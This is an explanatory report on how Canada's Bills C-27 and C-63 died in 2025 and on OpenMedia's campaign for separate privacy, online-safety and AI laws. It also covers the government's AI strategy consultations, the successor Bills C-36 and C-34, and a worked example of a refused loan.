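# The death of Canada's Bill C-27 and its AI act in 2025, and OpenMedia's demands for what replaces them

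## How Bills C-27 and C-63 died in January 2025

Two Canadian government bills on digital policy, C-27 and C-63, died in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued. C-27, introduced in June 2022, would have replaced the country's private-sector privacy law and enacted its first federal statute on artificial intelligence, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). C-63, introduced in February 2024, would have created a regulator for social media platforms and toughened the law on hate speech. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and on his advice the Governor General prorogued Parliament, ending the session and all unfinished government bills with it. The two bills could still have been revived at the stage they had reached, until an election was called eleven weeks later.

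OpenMedia, a digital rights group based in Vancouver, had campaigned on both bills. It describes itself as a registered non-profit and a "community-driven organization" that works for an open, affordable and surveillance-free internet. In an undated message, it told supporters that small donations made up more than half of its funding and that companies such as the internet provider TekSavvy also donated. Its executive director, Matt Hatfield, testified on C-27 before a House of Commons committee in November 2023, and openparliament.ca lists him among the witnesses on C-63 a year later.

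### What the bills would have done

C-27 was an omnibus bill that packaged three new acts into 40 clauses, according to *Bill C-27*, a Library of Parliament paper by Charland, Savoie and van den Berg (2022). The first, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act, would have replaced the main part of the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which dates from 2000. Companies would still have needed consent to use personal data, with new exceptions for some business activities. People would have gained the right to have their data erased and to have automated decisions about them explained. The Privacy Commissioner, the independent officer who oversees federal privacy law, could have issued binding orders but only recommended fines. The second act would have created a Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal to impose those fines, up to $10 million or 3% of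 a company's global revenue, whichever was greater, and to hear appeals from the Commissioner's decisions. The third act, AIDA, was new, but most of the first two repeated Bill C-11 of 2020, which had died when Parliament dissolved for the 2021 election.

AIDA covered the private sector but not government institutions. Its main duties applied to "high-impact" AI systems, which later regulations were to define. Anyone who designed, developed or made available an AI system would have had to assess whether it met that definition. If it did, they would have had to set up measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm or biased output, and monitor whether those measures worked. Harm meant physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to their property, or economic loss. Biased output meant an unjustified adverse distinction on a ground prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights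 Act, such as race or sex. The bill also required record-keeping, a published plain-language description of a system in use, and notice to the responsible minister if use of the system caused or was likely to cause material harm. The same minister would have enforced the act. A company that broke these rules could have been fined up to $10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater.

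In November 2023, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023), François-Philippe Champagne, sent the committee studying the bill a set of amendments to the June 2022 text of AIDA. The amendments covered, among other things, high-impact systems, the division of duties along the AI supply chain and new obligations for general-purpose systems. The law firm Fasken, in *Prorogation's Digital Impact* (2025), described this as an attempt to "re-architect the law" while Parliament was still considering it.

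C-63 had four parts, which Benmoussa, Chénier and colleagues (2024), in *Bill C-63*, set out for the Library of Parliament:

- Part 1, the Online Harms Act, would have made social media services reduce their users' exposure to seven kinds of content: content that foments hatred, incites violence, incites extremism or terrorism, sexually victimizes a child, bullies a child or induces a child to self-harm, and intimate images shared without consent. A Digital Safety Commission would have enforced it, with fines that Blakes (2025), another law firm, put at up to 6% of global revenue.
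- Part 2 would have added a hate crime offence to the Criminal Code and raised the maximum sentences for hate propaganda.
- Part 3 would have let people bring complaints about online hate speech under the Canadian Human Rights Act.
- Part 4 would have widened the duty of internet services to report child sexual abuse material.

OpenMedia had mixed views on each bill. It had pressed for privacy reform for years and still lists the introduction of C-27 as a milestone. But in *Stakeholders present key artificial intelligence amendments to Bill C-27*, it called AIDA "a rushed Bill from the start" and offered MPs amendments in case the bill went ahead.

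OpenMedia praised Part 1 of C-63 in *Explaining Bill C-63, The Online Harms Act*. Part 1 exempted private messages, gave researchers access to platform data, and limited the 24-hour takedown rule to child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The group wanted Parts 2 and 3 removed. It objected to life sentences for hate offences, penalties of up to $70,000 for online speech, and a power for judges to impose conditions such as curfews on people who had committed no crime but seemed likely to commit a hate offence. OpenMedia said it would "regretfully" advise MPs to vote against the bill if it left committee with those provisions intact.

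### C-27 in committee

A Canadian bill needs three readings in the House of Commons and three in the Senate, with detailed study in committee along the way, and then Royal Assent. C-27 did not pass the House. According to the Parliament of Canada's official record, *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session*, the bill was introduced on 16 June 2022 and first debated that November. The House approved it at second reading on 24 April 2023 in two votes, 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, and sent it to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. The committee held 34 meetings on it between September 2023 and September 2024.

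The committee spent the first 21 of those meetings mostly on evidence. Mondaq's *Bill C-27 timeline of developments*, by the law firm Gowling WLG, counts 69 witnesses, and harms from AI came up in about two-thirds of the meetings. In April 2024 the committee turned to clause-by-clause review, in which members debate and vote on amendments in the order of the text. By November it had considered eleven amendments: eight from the Conservatives, two from the government and one from the New Democrats (NDP). It was still on clause 2, but that clause contained the entire privacy act, so the committee had made more progress than the number suggests. It had not yet reached AIDA, which was clause 39.

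The obstacle was the tribunal, which the Liberals wanted to keep and the Conservatives saw as an extra layer of bureaucracy. A Conservative amendment, set out in the House of Commons' *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024) for 26 September, would have let the Privacy Commissioner impose penalties directly, and companies that disagreed could have gone to court. The Liberals held a minority of seats, and according to the Bloc Québécois member, Jean-Denis Garon, all three opposition parties opposed them on this point.

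That day's meeting was the last on the bill. The transcript, the House of Commons' *Evidence, Number 136* (2024), covers an hour and three-quarters, and the committee discussed the amendment for only a few minutes of that. Most of the rest dealt with Conservative motions, one about documents from a green technology fund and another about subsidies for electric vehicle plants. The chair sent home early the officials who had come to answer questions. Members then argued about who was to blame for the delay. Champagne had told reporters the day before that the opposition had been slowing the bill for over a year. Rick Perkins, for the Conservatives, replied that the Liberals had filibustered five of the ten clause-by-clause meetings to protect the tribunal, and that the minister had let the bill sit for a year before second reading. (The second-reading vote came ten months after the bill was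 introduced, and debate began within five.) Ryan Turnbull, for the Liberals, called the same meetings vigorous debate. Garon said the delay was "everybody's fault and nobody's fault at the same time." Perkins withdrew a motion accusing the Liberals of a filibuster, and the committee agreed on a letter asking Champagne to be more careful in public.

Brian Masse of the NDP wanted to save the privacy work but doubted that the committee could "legitimately get to the AI stuff." He thought AIDA probably could not clear the Senate in time even if Parliament ran its full term.

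The parties had in fact agreed on a way forward three days earlier. According to the House of Commons' *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024) for 23 September, they would study credit card practices while they negotiated over the tribunal in private, and return to C-27 on 21 October. That meeting did not take place, and in November the committee confirmed that its study of C-27 would stay on hold until at least February 2025.

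### The standoff in the House and the split of C-63

By then the House had nearly stopped working. It had ordered the government to produce documents about Sustainable Development Technology Canada, a green technology fund, so that they could go to the police. The Conservatives said the government had failed to comply, and from late September they kept a debate on the matter going. The debate took priority over ordinary business because it concerned parliamentary privilege, meaning the House's own powers. The government called the order an abuse of Parliament's powers, and few bills passed that autumn, according to *Death on the order paper* in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine.

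This standoff explains the fate of C-63 better than that of C-27. The industry committee had reached its impasse over C-27's tribunal in the spring, months before the privilege debate began, and a return to normal House business would not have resolved it. C-63, however, needed debating time in the House. The Parliament of Canada's *C-63, 44th Parliament, 1st session* records two days of second-reading debate, on 7 June and 23 September 2024, but no vote, which the bill needed before it could go to committee.

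To get around the obstacles facing Bill C-63, Justice Minister Arif Virani announced on 4 December that he would split it, The Canadian Press reported (Duggan, 2024, *Justice Minister Arif Virani says controversial online harms bill to be split*). Parts 1 and 4 would go ahead, and Parts 2 and 3 would wait. OpenMedia had asked for this split, and in its *Now Online Harms Bill C-63 can be a win for Canada* (2024), Hatfield called it "a huge win for Canadians." On 5 December the justice committee began a pre-study, which examines a bill's subject matter before the House formally refers the bill to committee. *Evidence, Number 125* (House of Commons, 2024) is the transcript of the first hearing. Two more hearings followed.

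Virani still meant to pass both halves of C-63, according to CPAC's *Justice Minister urges opposition to pass online harms protection for children*, and said he was open to suggestions for improving the hate provisions. OpenMedia overstated the government's position when it later wrote that the government had signalled its willingness to drop Parts 2 and 3. The split never took effect because the government could not get the cooperation it needed from other parties, and C-63 was still one bill at second reading when the session ended.

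### Prorogation, revival and dissolution

*The Parliamentary Cycle*, a chapter of the House of Commons procedure manual, sets out the rules for prorogation, which ends a parliamentary session. The Governor General uses this Crown power on the prime minister's advice. Committees cease to exist and their instructions from the House lapse, so the industry committee lost its mandate to study C-27 and the justice committee's pre-study of C-63 ended. Unfinished business dies on the order paper, the House's official agenda. Bills without Royal Assent are, in the manual's words, "entirely terminated," and a government that still wants one must introduce it again as if it had never existed.

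The House can get around that last rule at the start of a new session by reinstating a bill at the stage it had reached in the previous one, either by unanimous consent or by adopting a motion after notice and debate. It has also occasionally amended its standing orders provisionally so that bills carry over. Had the House done any of this in March 2025, C-27 could have returned to the industry committee at clause 2, and C-63 to second-reading debate. But the minority government would have needed opposition support, and every opposition party was threatening to bring it down. Fasken called the chance of reinstatement "remote."

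Unlike ministers' bills, bills from individual members that begin in the Commons have carried over automatically from one session to the next since 2003. Under the manual's rule, Bill C-412, a Conservative alternative to C-63 from the MP Michelle Rempel Garner, survived prorogation. *Four cyber bills dead on the order paper as Parliament prorogued* (2025), published by the trade publication The Wire Report, wrongly included C-412 among the bills that died.

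The election ended any chance of reinstating C-27 or C-63. Parliament was due back on 24 March 2025 for a new session, in which someone might have moved to reinstate them. That session never opened, because on 23 March an election was called for 28 April, as Wagner (2025) noted in a bulletin for Gowling WLG. Dissolution ends the whole Parliament rather than a single session, and everything on the order paper dies with it, including private members' bills. Any successor to either bill would have to start again from first reading in the next Parliament.

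### OpenMedia's reaction

Hatfield spoke to The Wire Report within days of the prorogation. He considered C-27 the biggest mess the government had left behind. "Canadians should have gotten privacy legislation," he said, adding that the country had waited about a decade for an update. This was the second Parliament in a row to end without one. On C-63, he defended the new regulator, the part the Conservatives most disliked. He thought it could handle complicated problems, which "the courts are not well positioned to do on their own." Polls then pointed to a Conservative government, which he expected to bring back something close to C-412. He said the two Liberal bills were "not going to move under this Parliament" but that the next one should take them up.

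Early in the year, his colleague Jenna Fung published a longer assessment. *Digital laws in limbo* (Fung, 2025) described parliamentary activity, including work on bills, as on hold until 24 March, and set out two scenarios. In the first, which Fung thought unlikely, an opposition party would decide to support the government and Parliament could take up the bills again. Even then, she thought they had little chance of passing. C-63 still had to get through committee, the House and the Senate before the summer recess. C-27 was midway through the privacy amendments, with the Conservatives and the NDP demanding protections that the government opposed. In the second, the government would lose a confidence vote, and the election that followed would end every active bill.

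Fasken, Blakes and Wagner, law firms writing in the same weeks, said instead that the bills had been dead since 6 January. They were right on the procedure, because under the manual a government bill has no period in which it merely waits. Fung's first scenario depended on the House deciding to reinstate the bills, a step she did not mention. Her account is easier to understand given that, until an election, the bills could still have come back with their progress intact. Constantine Karbaliotis, a privacy lawyer, likewise told IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, that C-27 would die "once an election is called." The disagreement made little practical difference, since nearly everyone, Hatfield included, expected the two bills to go no further. The election was called the day before MPs were to return, so the confidence vote that Fung had imagined never took place.

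Even people who had worked on the bills did not all agree that losing them was bad. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told IAPP that starting again from scratch on privacy would be a mistake after so much consultation and debate. David Fraser, a privacy lawyer in Halifax, had mixed feelings, telling National Magazine that AIDA had been "half-baked" and that the department now had time to consult and write something better. OpenMedia regretted losing the privacy reform, though it had wanted a stronger one. It had also just won the separation it had asked for in C-63, but the half it supported lapsed along with the half it opposed. Fung promised that the group would press the next government for new legislation on online abuse, privacy and AI.

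She wrote that C-27's best chance lay in separating the privacy reforms from the AI rules, with the government also agreeing to stronger privacy provisions. The committee record gives her some support. The AI part never reached a vote there, but it added to the work facing the committee and then the Senate, and members discussed removing it without reaching agreement, according to Gowling WLG (2025). Separation alone would not have been enough, because the dispute that stopped the committee was about the privacy tribunal and would have stayed in the privacy bill. Scassa also favoured severing AIDA if a new government brought C-27 back, and in May the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (2025) published a joint letter to the new government arguing against bills packaged this way.

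## The demand for separate bills and public consultation

In late May 2025, a month after the election, nine organizations and five individual experts wrote to Prime Minister Mark Carney about how to replace the lost bills. The signatories of OpenMedia's *Civil Society Joint Letter* included the Canadian Civil Liberties Association and Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa. The letter also went to the ministers of industry, justice and Canadian identity, and to Evan Solomon, whom Carney had just appointed Canada's first minister for AI. The signatories wanted the government to plan its digital policy as a whole but legislate on one subject at a time.

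### The case against bundling

The signatories based their case on their own work on C-27 and C-63. They argued that each bill covered more than a committee could study properly, and that MPs received so much feedback that acting on it was "near impossible." AIDA made this worse because the government had introduced it without consulting the public and then kept revising it.

Bundling had also weakened support for the bills. Several signatories had liked parts of C-27 or C-63 but could not endorse the whole, which left the legislation with "few strong defenders." Because no part could pass without the rest, proposals that had already gone through years of review had to wait for others whose review had barely begun.

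The letter ended with five requests:

- Put one department in charge of coordinating digital policy, with authority to draw on the rest of government.
- Introduce separate bills, each on a clearly defined issue such as privacy or online safety.
- Give each bill enough time for debate, committee study and amendment.
- Hold a full and open public consultation on any priority issue that has not yet had one.
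- Start with overdue reforms that enjoy broad consensus, such as stronger online privacy and action on the most easily identifiable illegal harms.

The signatories blamed bundling "in significant part" for the failure of both bills, a stronger claim than the parliamentary record supports. Splitting C-63 would have separated its online harms part from the disputed hate speech provisions, but the standoff that had stalled the House would still have held it up. A privacy bill without AIDA would have needed less committee time, but the parties would still have had to agree on the tribunal.

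The government later separated the subjects, introducing a privacy bill, C-36, and an online safety bill, C-34, in June 2026 (Government of Canada, 2026). Neither bill brings back AIDA as a general AI statute, although C-34 would cover some chatbots and C-36 some automated decisions. The request for public consultation led to a longer dispute.

### The 30-day sprint

Solomon's department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), consulted the public on AI from 1 to 31 October 2025, in what the government called a "national sprint." The consultation was for a new national strategy rather than a bill, so it covered investment, skills and computing infrastructure as well as regulation.

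ISED's summary, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), reports that more than 11,300 people and organizations took part. They gave about 64,600 answers to 26 questions, an average of fewer than six answers per respondent. About 83% responded as individuals. Business representatives made up 19% of respondents, and privacy advocates and legal professionals 2%. Civil society groups were counted under "other," along with artists, engineers and teachers.

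Fourteen of the 26 questions were about research, adoption, commercialization and the growth of Canadian AI companies. One was "What supports would make our champions own the podium?" Three came under the heading of safe AI and public trust, including one on what regulations and standards Canada needed. The others covered skills, infrastructure and security.

Rana Sarhan criticized this selection of questions in *Five Questions Minister Evan Solomon Forgot to Ask About AI*, written for OpenMedia. She wrote that nearly every question was about speeding up adoption, commercializing research or expanding industry, and listed five neglected subjects: the environment, copyright, jobs, education and misinformation. "Nearly every" was an overstatement, since only a little over half of the questions fit her description. Three questions also covered education, and one of them mentioned AI's limitations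 and biases. But she was right about the other four subjects, since no question asked about data centres' use of water and energy, the use of artists' work to train AI, job losses or misinformation.

Alongside the questionnaire, Solomon appointed a task force of experts, which grew from 26 to 28 members. Each took one theme and consulted colleagues, and together they produced 32 reports. Four members handled safe AI and public trust: a dean of engineering, the chief AI officer of the Canadian AI company Cohere, the director of a research centre on media and democracy, and a law student. Scassa writes in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the government hurriedly added the student after a large group of Black scholars protested that the task force had no Black members. CUPE (2025), a union representing public employees, had a staff member on the task force but still objected in a November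 letter to Solomon that the tight timeline limited meaningful participation.

### The open letter and OpenMedia's boycott

On the last day of the sprint, 41 organizations and more than 120 individuals sent Solomon and Industry Minister Mélanie Joly an open letter rejecting it. The count comes from *CFE joins call for Carney government to implement better consultation* (2025), by the Centre for Free Expression, a signatory. The date comes from the letter's French version, Amnistie internationale's *Lettre ouverte au ministre de l’intelligence artificielle et de l’innovation numérique* (2025).

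The English text, BCCLA's *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*, demands that the government extend the deadline to 2 February 2026, which would have given the public four months in all. It also demands that the government reconstitute the task force to represent the people AI is most likely to harm, and rewrite the questionnaire, which the signatories considered biased toward business.

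They argued that a month was too short for groups with few resources to respond on such a complex subject. They described ten kinds of harm, from discriminatory hiring software to sexual deepfakes, to show how much the questionnaire had left out, though they noted that they did not all agree on every point. They also objected to Solomon saying he wanted to move away from "over-indexing" on harm prevention. They believed the government had already decided what it wanted and was looking for public approval, so they refused to take part and promised to hold their own consultation.

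OpenMedia is on the open letter's published list of signatories, and Fung confirms that it signed in *Canada’s Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest*. In a separate letter to Solomon on 5 November, OpenMedia (2025) said that it and many partners had "chosen to boycott answering the biased questions" of a process they found anonymous, opaque and inadequate. It said the questions were written mainly from industry's perspective and left out the issues Canadians most wanted the government to address: human rights, privacy, the environment and democratic integrity. OpenMedia instead sent recommendations based on a survey of its own supporters from that August. The first was to start a broad public consultation.

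OpenMedia's boycott was narrower than that of the open letter's signatories, who refused to take part. OpenMedia rejected the questionnaire but supported the idea of a new strategy, and it gave the government detailed advice five days after the deadline. Others did much the same, and ISED received close to 300 papers and letters that did not directly answer its questions. It summarized those from businesses, government bodies and non-governmental organizations in a separate part of its report. The Privacy Commissioner, however, took part in the sprint. In *OPC Submission to ISED consultation on a renewed AI strategy*, Dufresne (2025) welcomed Solomon's plan to bring back privacy legislation modelled on parts of C-27.

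The critics' own consultation, the People's Consultation on AI, opened on 21 January 2026. It offered guides for holding local discussions and sending in the results, and it accepted anything from neighbourhood conversations to expert analysis. OpenMedia supported it publicly through a statement by its executive director, Matt Hatfield, in the launch announcement, ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI* (2026). Hatfield accused the government of "putting business interests ahead" of AI's effects on rights, the environment and democracy. The statement doesn't establish whether OpenMedia helped organize the consultation or sent in a submission.

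The organizers extended the consultation deadline from 15 March to 23 March. A week later they sent the results to Carney, Joly and Solomon in an email that Marita (2026), a participant, forwarded to a mailing list. By then the open letter had 275 signatories.

The consultation drew 65 submissions, according to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). Several dealt with job losses. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association asked for mandatory equity and human rights assessments of public sector AI systems. Other submissions raised the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had deactivated the shooter's ChatGPT account over violent activity but had not told the police. There were far fewer submissions than the 11,300 participants in the government's consultation, though some submissions came from groups. The submissions could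 show which concerns the government's questions had missed, but not how many Canadians shared them.

### The government's defence and its summary

The government did not extend the public's deadline or rewrite the questionnaire. Solomon defended the sprint before two House of Commons committees in 2026. The Wire Report's *Canadians concerned about AI’s impact on environment, children* (2026) dates his first appearance, before the science committee, to 2 February.

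Solomon called the process open and transparent, according to the transcript, openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #22 for Science and Research*. Maxime Blanchette-Joncas of the Bloc Québécois had just checked the department's website, where he found a summary instead of the submissions, and he asked who had taken part. Solomon answered that he had promised only summaries and would not publish the names of 11,000 people. In December, however, he had said the comments would become public once the work was finished, Global News reported. The department did release the answers as a dataset, along with the task force's reports. Scassa thought this should become standard practice because it let outsiders check the government's account.

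The ethics committee pressed him on the open letter and on the use of AI to analyze the answers. Luc Thériault, also of the Bloc, read out part of the letter and quoted a professor who likened using AI to report on AI to a dog chewing its own tail. He also worried that people could have flooded an anonymous consultation with AI-generated answers.

Solomon replied that AI had done in eight days what would otherwise have taken eight to ten months. According to the transcript, openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #26 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, he said that the AI summaries "were not determinative," that his staff had also worked on the material, and that he had read the task force's reports himself. He added that the strategy was not yet final and that other consultations would follow. The letter was addressed to Solomon and listed its 160 signatories at the end. When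 Thériault asked how many of them he had met, Solomon said he did not know who they were.

His argument about speed explains why the department used AI but not why the public had only 30 days. The government published its strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026, seven months after the sprint closed. If the government had accepted the critics' deadline, it would still have had four months to read the answers and finish the strategy. Solomon himself said the sorting took about a week.

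ISED disclosed that it used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sort the answers into themes, and that staff checked the results at several stages. It reported a success rate of at least 90% in categorizing answers. Some of the models' wording went directly into the published summary.

The answers were less favourable to industry than the questions. On public trust, respondents asked for independent audits and clear disclosure of AI use. Many were sceptical of generative AI and wanted strict regulation, with penalties for companies that broke the rules. Across the themes, respondents raised job losses, environmental damage and the unauthorized use of creative work, all of which Sarhan had found missing from the questionnaire. The department concluded that opinion was divided between optimism and scepticism. *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, a keyword analysis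 of the raw answers by the technology news site BetaKit, likewise found about as much concern over harms as interest in economic benefits.

The summary was a weaker guide to what people thought. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* pointed out that it did not give the number of people who held each view. The summary also left out the controversy over the sprint. Scassa found calls for regulation throughout the document, but its conclusion reported a "general consensus" on certification standards, audits and AI literacy. She wrote that without a legal framework, these amount to self-regulation, which she suspected the government had been moving toward anyway.

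Geist made a similar complaint about the task force. Its members agreed that trust mattered but disagreed on how to regulate. Some wanted rules quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and hurt Canadian firms. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist argued that the summary largely hid this disagreement. He compared it with summaries of the reports that he had generated with ChatGPT and Perplexity, so his evidence also depended on AI. But the reports are public, so readers can check both versions against them.

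### The 2026 consultation on AI transparency

On 23 July 2026 the government opened another consultation, on AI transparency, meaning the information that people, businesses and regulators can get about AI systems and their use. It ran until 23 September, twice as long as the sprint but half the four months requested in the open letter.

The new consultation was much narrower than the sprint, which had covered almost everything a national AI strategy might contain. It dealt with five areas: labelling AI-generated content, telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, providing information about how systems work and what they can do, reporting serious incidents, and tracking AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Jobs and the environment came up in the discussion paper only as background, and copyright mainly in relation to whether developers should disclose their training data.

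The consultation had almost as many questions as before, 24 instead of 26, but gave participants more background information. ISED's discussion paper, *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* (2026), explained the problem in each area, with a case study, and described what companies already did and what the law required in Canada and abroad. In one case, a car dealership tried to withdraw an offer for a Toronto man's car because a chatbot had made it by mistake. The paper included four questions on each area and four on the subject as a whole.

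The questions had also changed, from how to help companies grow during the sprint to when people needed to know that they were dealing with AI, who should be responsible for telling them, and whether existing laws and business practices were enough. Respondents who thought they were not enough could suggest anything from voluntary codes to regulation. The department wrote that the strategy did not "predetermine the outcomes" and that the answers would inform whether it needed to act at all. But only the outcome on transparency was still open in this way. The strategy had already set the government's wider priorities, and the privacy and online safety bills were already before Parliament.

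OpenMedia took part this time, sending its comments on the closing day. It set out its recommendations under the government's headings, though it drew again on its 2025 survey. In a summary published in October, OpenMedia (2026) welcomed a "participatory process" that would hear from a wider range of people before the government took further regulatory steps. It also warned the government not to treat disclosure as the answer to every problem with AI.

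## The protections OpenMedia wants and the government's answer

In its November 2025 and September 2026 submissions, OpenMedia asked for more AI legislation than the government has proposed. Both submissions drew on its August 2025 survey of supporters. Bills C-36, on privacy, and C-34, on online safety, would partly meet some of OpenMedia's requests.

### The August 2025 survey

In August 2025 OpenMedia posted an online questionnaire in English and French and asked supporters across Canada to fill it in by the end of the month. It received 3,020 responses. Fung (2025), in *OpenMedia Survey*, reported these results, among others:

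- 64% wanted EU-style regulation, with stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, and 61% wanted ex-ante regulation, meaning rules that apply before a developer releases a system. Respondents could choose both.
- 95% thought that high-risk industries should face stricter rules than others.
- 77% opposed letting AI systems train on copyrighted work without the creator's permission.
- Large majorities would make it a crime to develop AI to defraud people (97%), use stolen data (96%), use AI to cause serious harm (95%) or create deepfakes (90%).
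- Of Solomon's four priorities, 81% chose Canadian sovereignty over AI, 34% public trust, 23% growth of the AI industry and 10% AI adoption.

Because the respondents chose themselves, these figures show what OpenMedia's supporters think and can't show what Canadians in general think, however many people responded. The questionnaire also included OpenMedia's own case for regulation. Its introduction described AI as having "infiltrated" everyday life, and a note below the questions warned that if people did not speak up, "others will shape the rules for us." Fung usually attributes the findings to "our community," but her headline is about what "Canadians" want. The November submission to Solomon generalizes further, for instance by saying that "Canadians believe" government, the media and healthcare should face tighter rules on AI.

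Some of the questions also make the results look stronger than they are. Few people would deny that "particularly high risk industries" need stricter rules. Fung describes all four proposed crimes as consistent with AIDA, but according to the questionnaire attached to OpenMedia's submission, only three came from AIDA. The fourth was a Liberal proposal about distributing deepfakes without consent, not creating them. The English version of the question on Solomon's priorities asked people to tick every one that was important to them, while the French version asked which was the most important. The 10% for adoption therefore means that few respondents ticked it, not that the other 90% opposed it.

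National polls are a better guide to general opinion because polling firms try to use representative samples. OpenMedia cited a Leger poll in which 85% of Canadians said that AI tools should be regulated. Its supporters seem close to the public on this point, as only 10% of them favoured minimal oversight and self-regulation. But the Leger figure does not show what kind of regulation people want. An Abacus Data poll asked 1,931 Canadians about surveillance pricing, in which companies use personal data to charge customers different prices. According to The Next Web's *Canada wants to stop companies from using your data to charge you*, 52% wanted to ban it and 31% would allow it under stricter rules. OpenMedia's evidence for public support of EU-style or ex-ante rules comes only from its own supporters.

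### OpenMedia's legal proposals

The November 2025 submission covered subjects from tax credits for news subscriptions to environmental assessments of data centres. Its central proposal for AI law was a system of risk tiers modelled on the European Union's. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI, places heavy duties on high-risk uses such as credit scoring, requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and leaves most other systems alone. AIDA also singled out riskier systems, but only in the private sector. Among OpenMedia's supporters, however, 83% wanted stricter rules for government and law enforcement, nearly the same share as wanted them for news and media (84%).

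OpenMedia did not say which uses belonged in which tier. It also asked for separate rules for analytical, generative, narrow and general models. Those categories sort AI by type of model, while the tiers sort it by use, and the same general model can write a poem or screen job applicants. The submission does not explain how the two systems would fit together.

OpenMedia also wanted ex-ante rules that would forbid AI from "some clearly harmful and manipulative behaviours." Such a ban would apply from the day a company released a system, so a regulator could act before anyone was hurt. The company would not necessarily need approval before release. Manipulation is hard to define because ordinary advertising also tries to influence people. One supporter quoted in the submission wanted limits on chatbots that manipulate people into buying things or influence how they vote.

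OpenMedia asked that developers be required to get explicit opt-in consent before training AI on someone's personal data or copyrighted work. Silence would not count as consent, and developers who ignored a refusal would face fines. Companies that run both AI models and a search engine or social network could not punish people for refusing. For example, a news site that kept its articles out of AI training would not lose its place in search results.

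Requiring permission would make training data harder to get, and OpenMedia acknowledged in its questionnaire that such limits could slow AI development in Canada. Even so, 84% of the supporters it asked thought permission should be required. OpenMedia also suggested looking at a levy on models trained on Canadian work. Levies usually pay creators as a group, whether or not each of them agreed, so a levy could supplement opt-in consent but would be a poor substitute for it.

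The submission proposed a quick and easy way for people to have deepfakes and other unauthorized uses of their likeness removed. Families of people who had died would have the same right, and victims could take legal action. OpenMedia set no deadline for removal and did not say how the law should treat parody, a notable gap for a group that had praised Bill C-63 for limiting its 24-hour takedown rule to two kinds of content.

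By September 2026 OpenMedia was asking for more detailed rules on labelling. It recommended visible marks that people would recognize, with standard icons, as well as invisible watermarks and data that records where content came from. It repeated its call for risk tiers and bans on manipulation. It also proposed that people be able to give or refuse consent when dealing with an AI system, contest its decisions, and appeal to a human.

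OpenMedia argued that telling people a company uses AI helps only if they can act on the information. A customer may have nowhere else to go if only a few companies offer the service. OpenMedia also worried about "disclosure fatigue" and wanted companies to save notices for important moments, such as when a system makes a consequential decision or when the customer could ask for a human instead.

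### Solomon's approach

Solomon set out a different approach in June 2025, in his first speech as AI minister. He said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" so that the economy could benefit from AI. Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation* (2025) reported that he would focus regulation on privacy and data protection. He said he did not want to restrain AI innovation, only to make sure it didn't hurt people.

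Besides his economic argument, he said it would be a "waste of time" for Canada to regulate alone, because international attempts to constrain AI had not worked and neither the United States nor China wanted to accept limits. He still expected some regulation, introduced in steps. He described C-27 as "not gone" but in need of re-examination, and later promised not to revive AIDA wholesale.

The government's national strategy, *AI for All*, followed the same approach in June 2026. According to ISED, its commitments included modernizing privacy law, regulating online safety, investing in AI safety and making AI more transparent. It did not include plans for a general AI statute. The government introduced C-34 six days after publishing the strategy and C-36 five days after that. Solomon started with privacy, as he had said he would.

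OpenMedia and Solomon agree that people will not adopt AI they do not trust, but they disagree about how much regulation is needed to build that trust. OpenMedia argued that widespread adoption would need "considerable regulation," and that protecting privacy, copyright and the environment was not over-indexing. Its survey shows that many supporters use AI little and worry about it, but not that they would use it more if Parliament passed stricter laws. OpenMedia had a better reply to the danger of acting alone, arguing that Canada could align its rules with the EU's. Solomon based his argument about that danger on the positions of the United States and China, without explaining why Canada could not work with Europe.

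### A refused loan under three sets of rules

Suppose a bank uses software to score loan applications and turns down a woman with a steady income. The software lowered her score for an unpaid debt that belongs to someone else with the same name.

Under PIPEDA, the current law, she can ask the bank what personal information it holds about her and have mistakes corrected. But PIPEDA has no specific rules on automated decisions, so it gives her no right to an explanation of how the software reached its result. She might never learn that the debt was the problem. She could complain to the Privacy Commissioner, who can investigate and make recommendations but cannot order the bank to do anything.

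C-36 would give her more protection. Osler's *The Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)* (2026), a law firm's guide to the bill, sets out the steps. The bank would have to publish a general account of its automated systems. If she asked, it would also have to explain in plain language what kinds of personal information the software used, where they came from and the main reasons for the result. She could then correct the mistake and make her case in writing to an employee with the power to review the decision. C-27 did not include this last step, although Quebec's privacy law already does.

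The rules would apply even if a loan officer made the final decision, because they cover software that assists human judgment as well as software that replaces it. They cover only decisions with a "legal or similarly significant effect," but a loan refusal would probably qualify. *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform*, from another law firm, Bennett Jones, lists credit among the uses that companies should be ready to explain.

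OpenMedia's proposals would also require the bank to tell her before the decision that software was going to assess her application, and would let her refuse. For the refusal to mean anything, the bank would presumably have to offer an assessment by a person. C-36 gives her no such choice, and Osler points out that it has no express right to object to automated decisions, unlike the EU's data protection law. The remedies after the decision are more similar. OpenMedia wants her to be able to appeal to a person, while C-36 lets her make written representations to one, which might not lead to a new decision as an appeal should.

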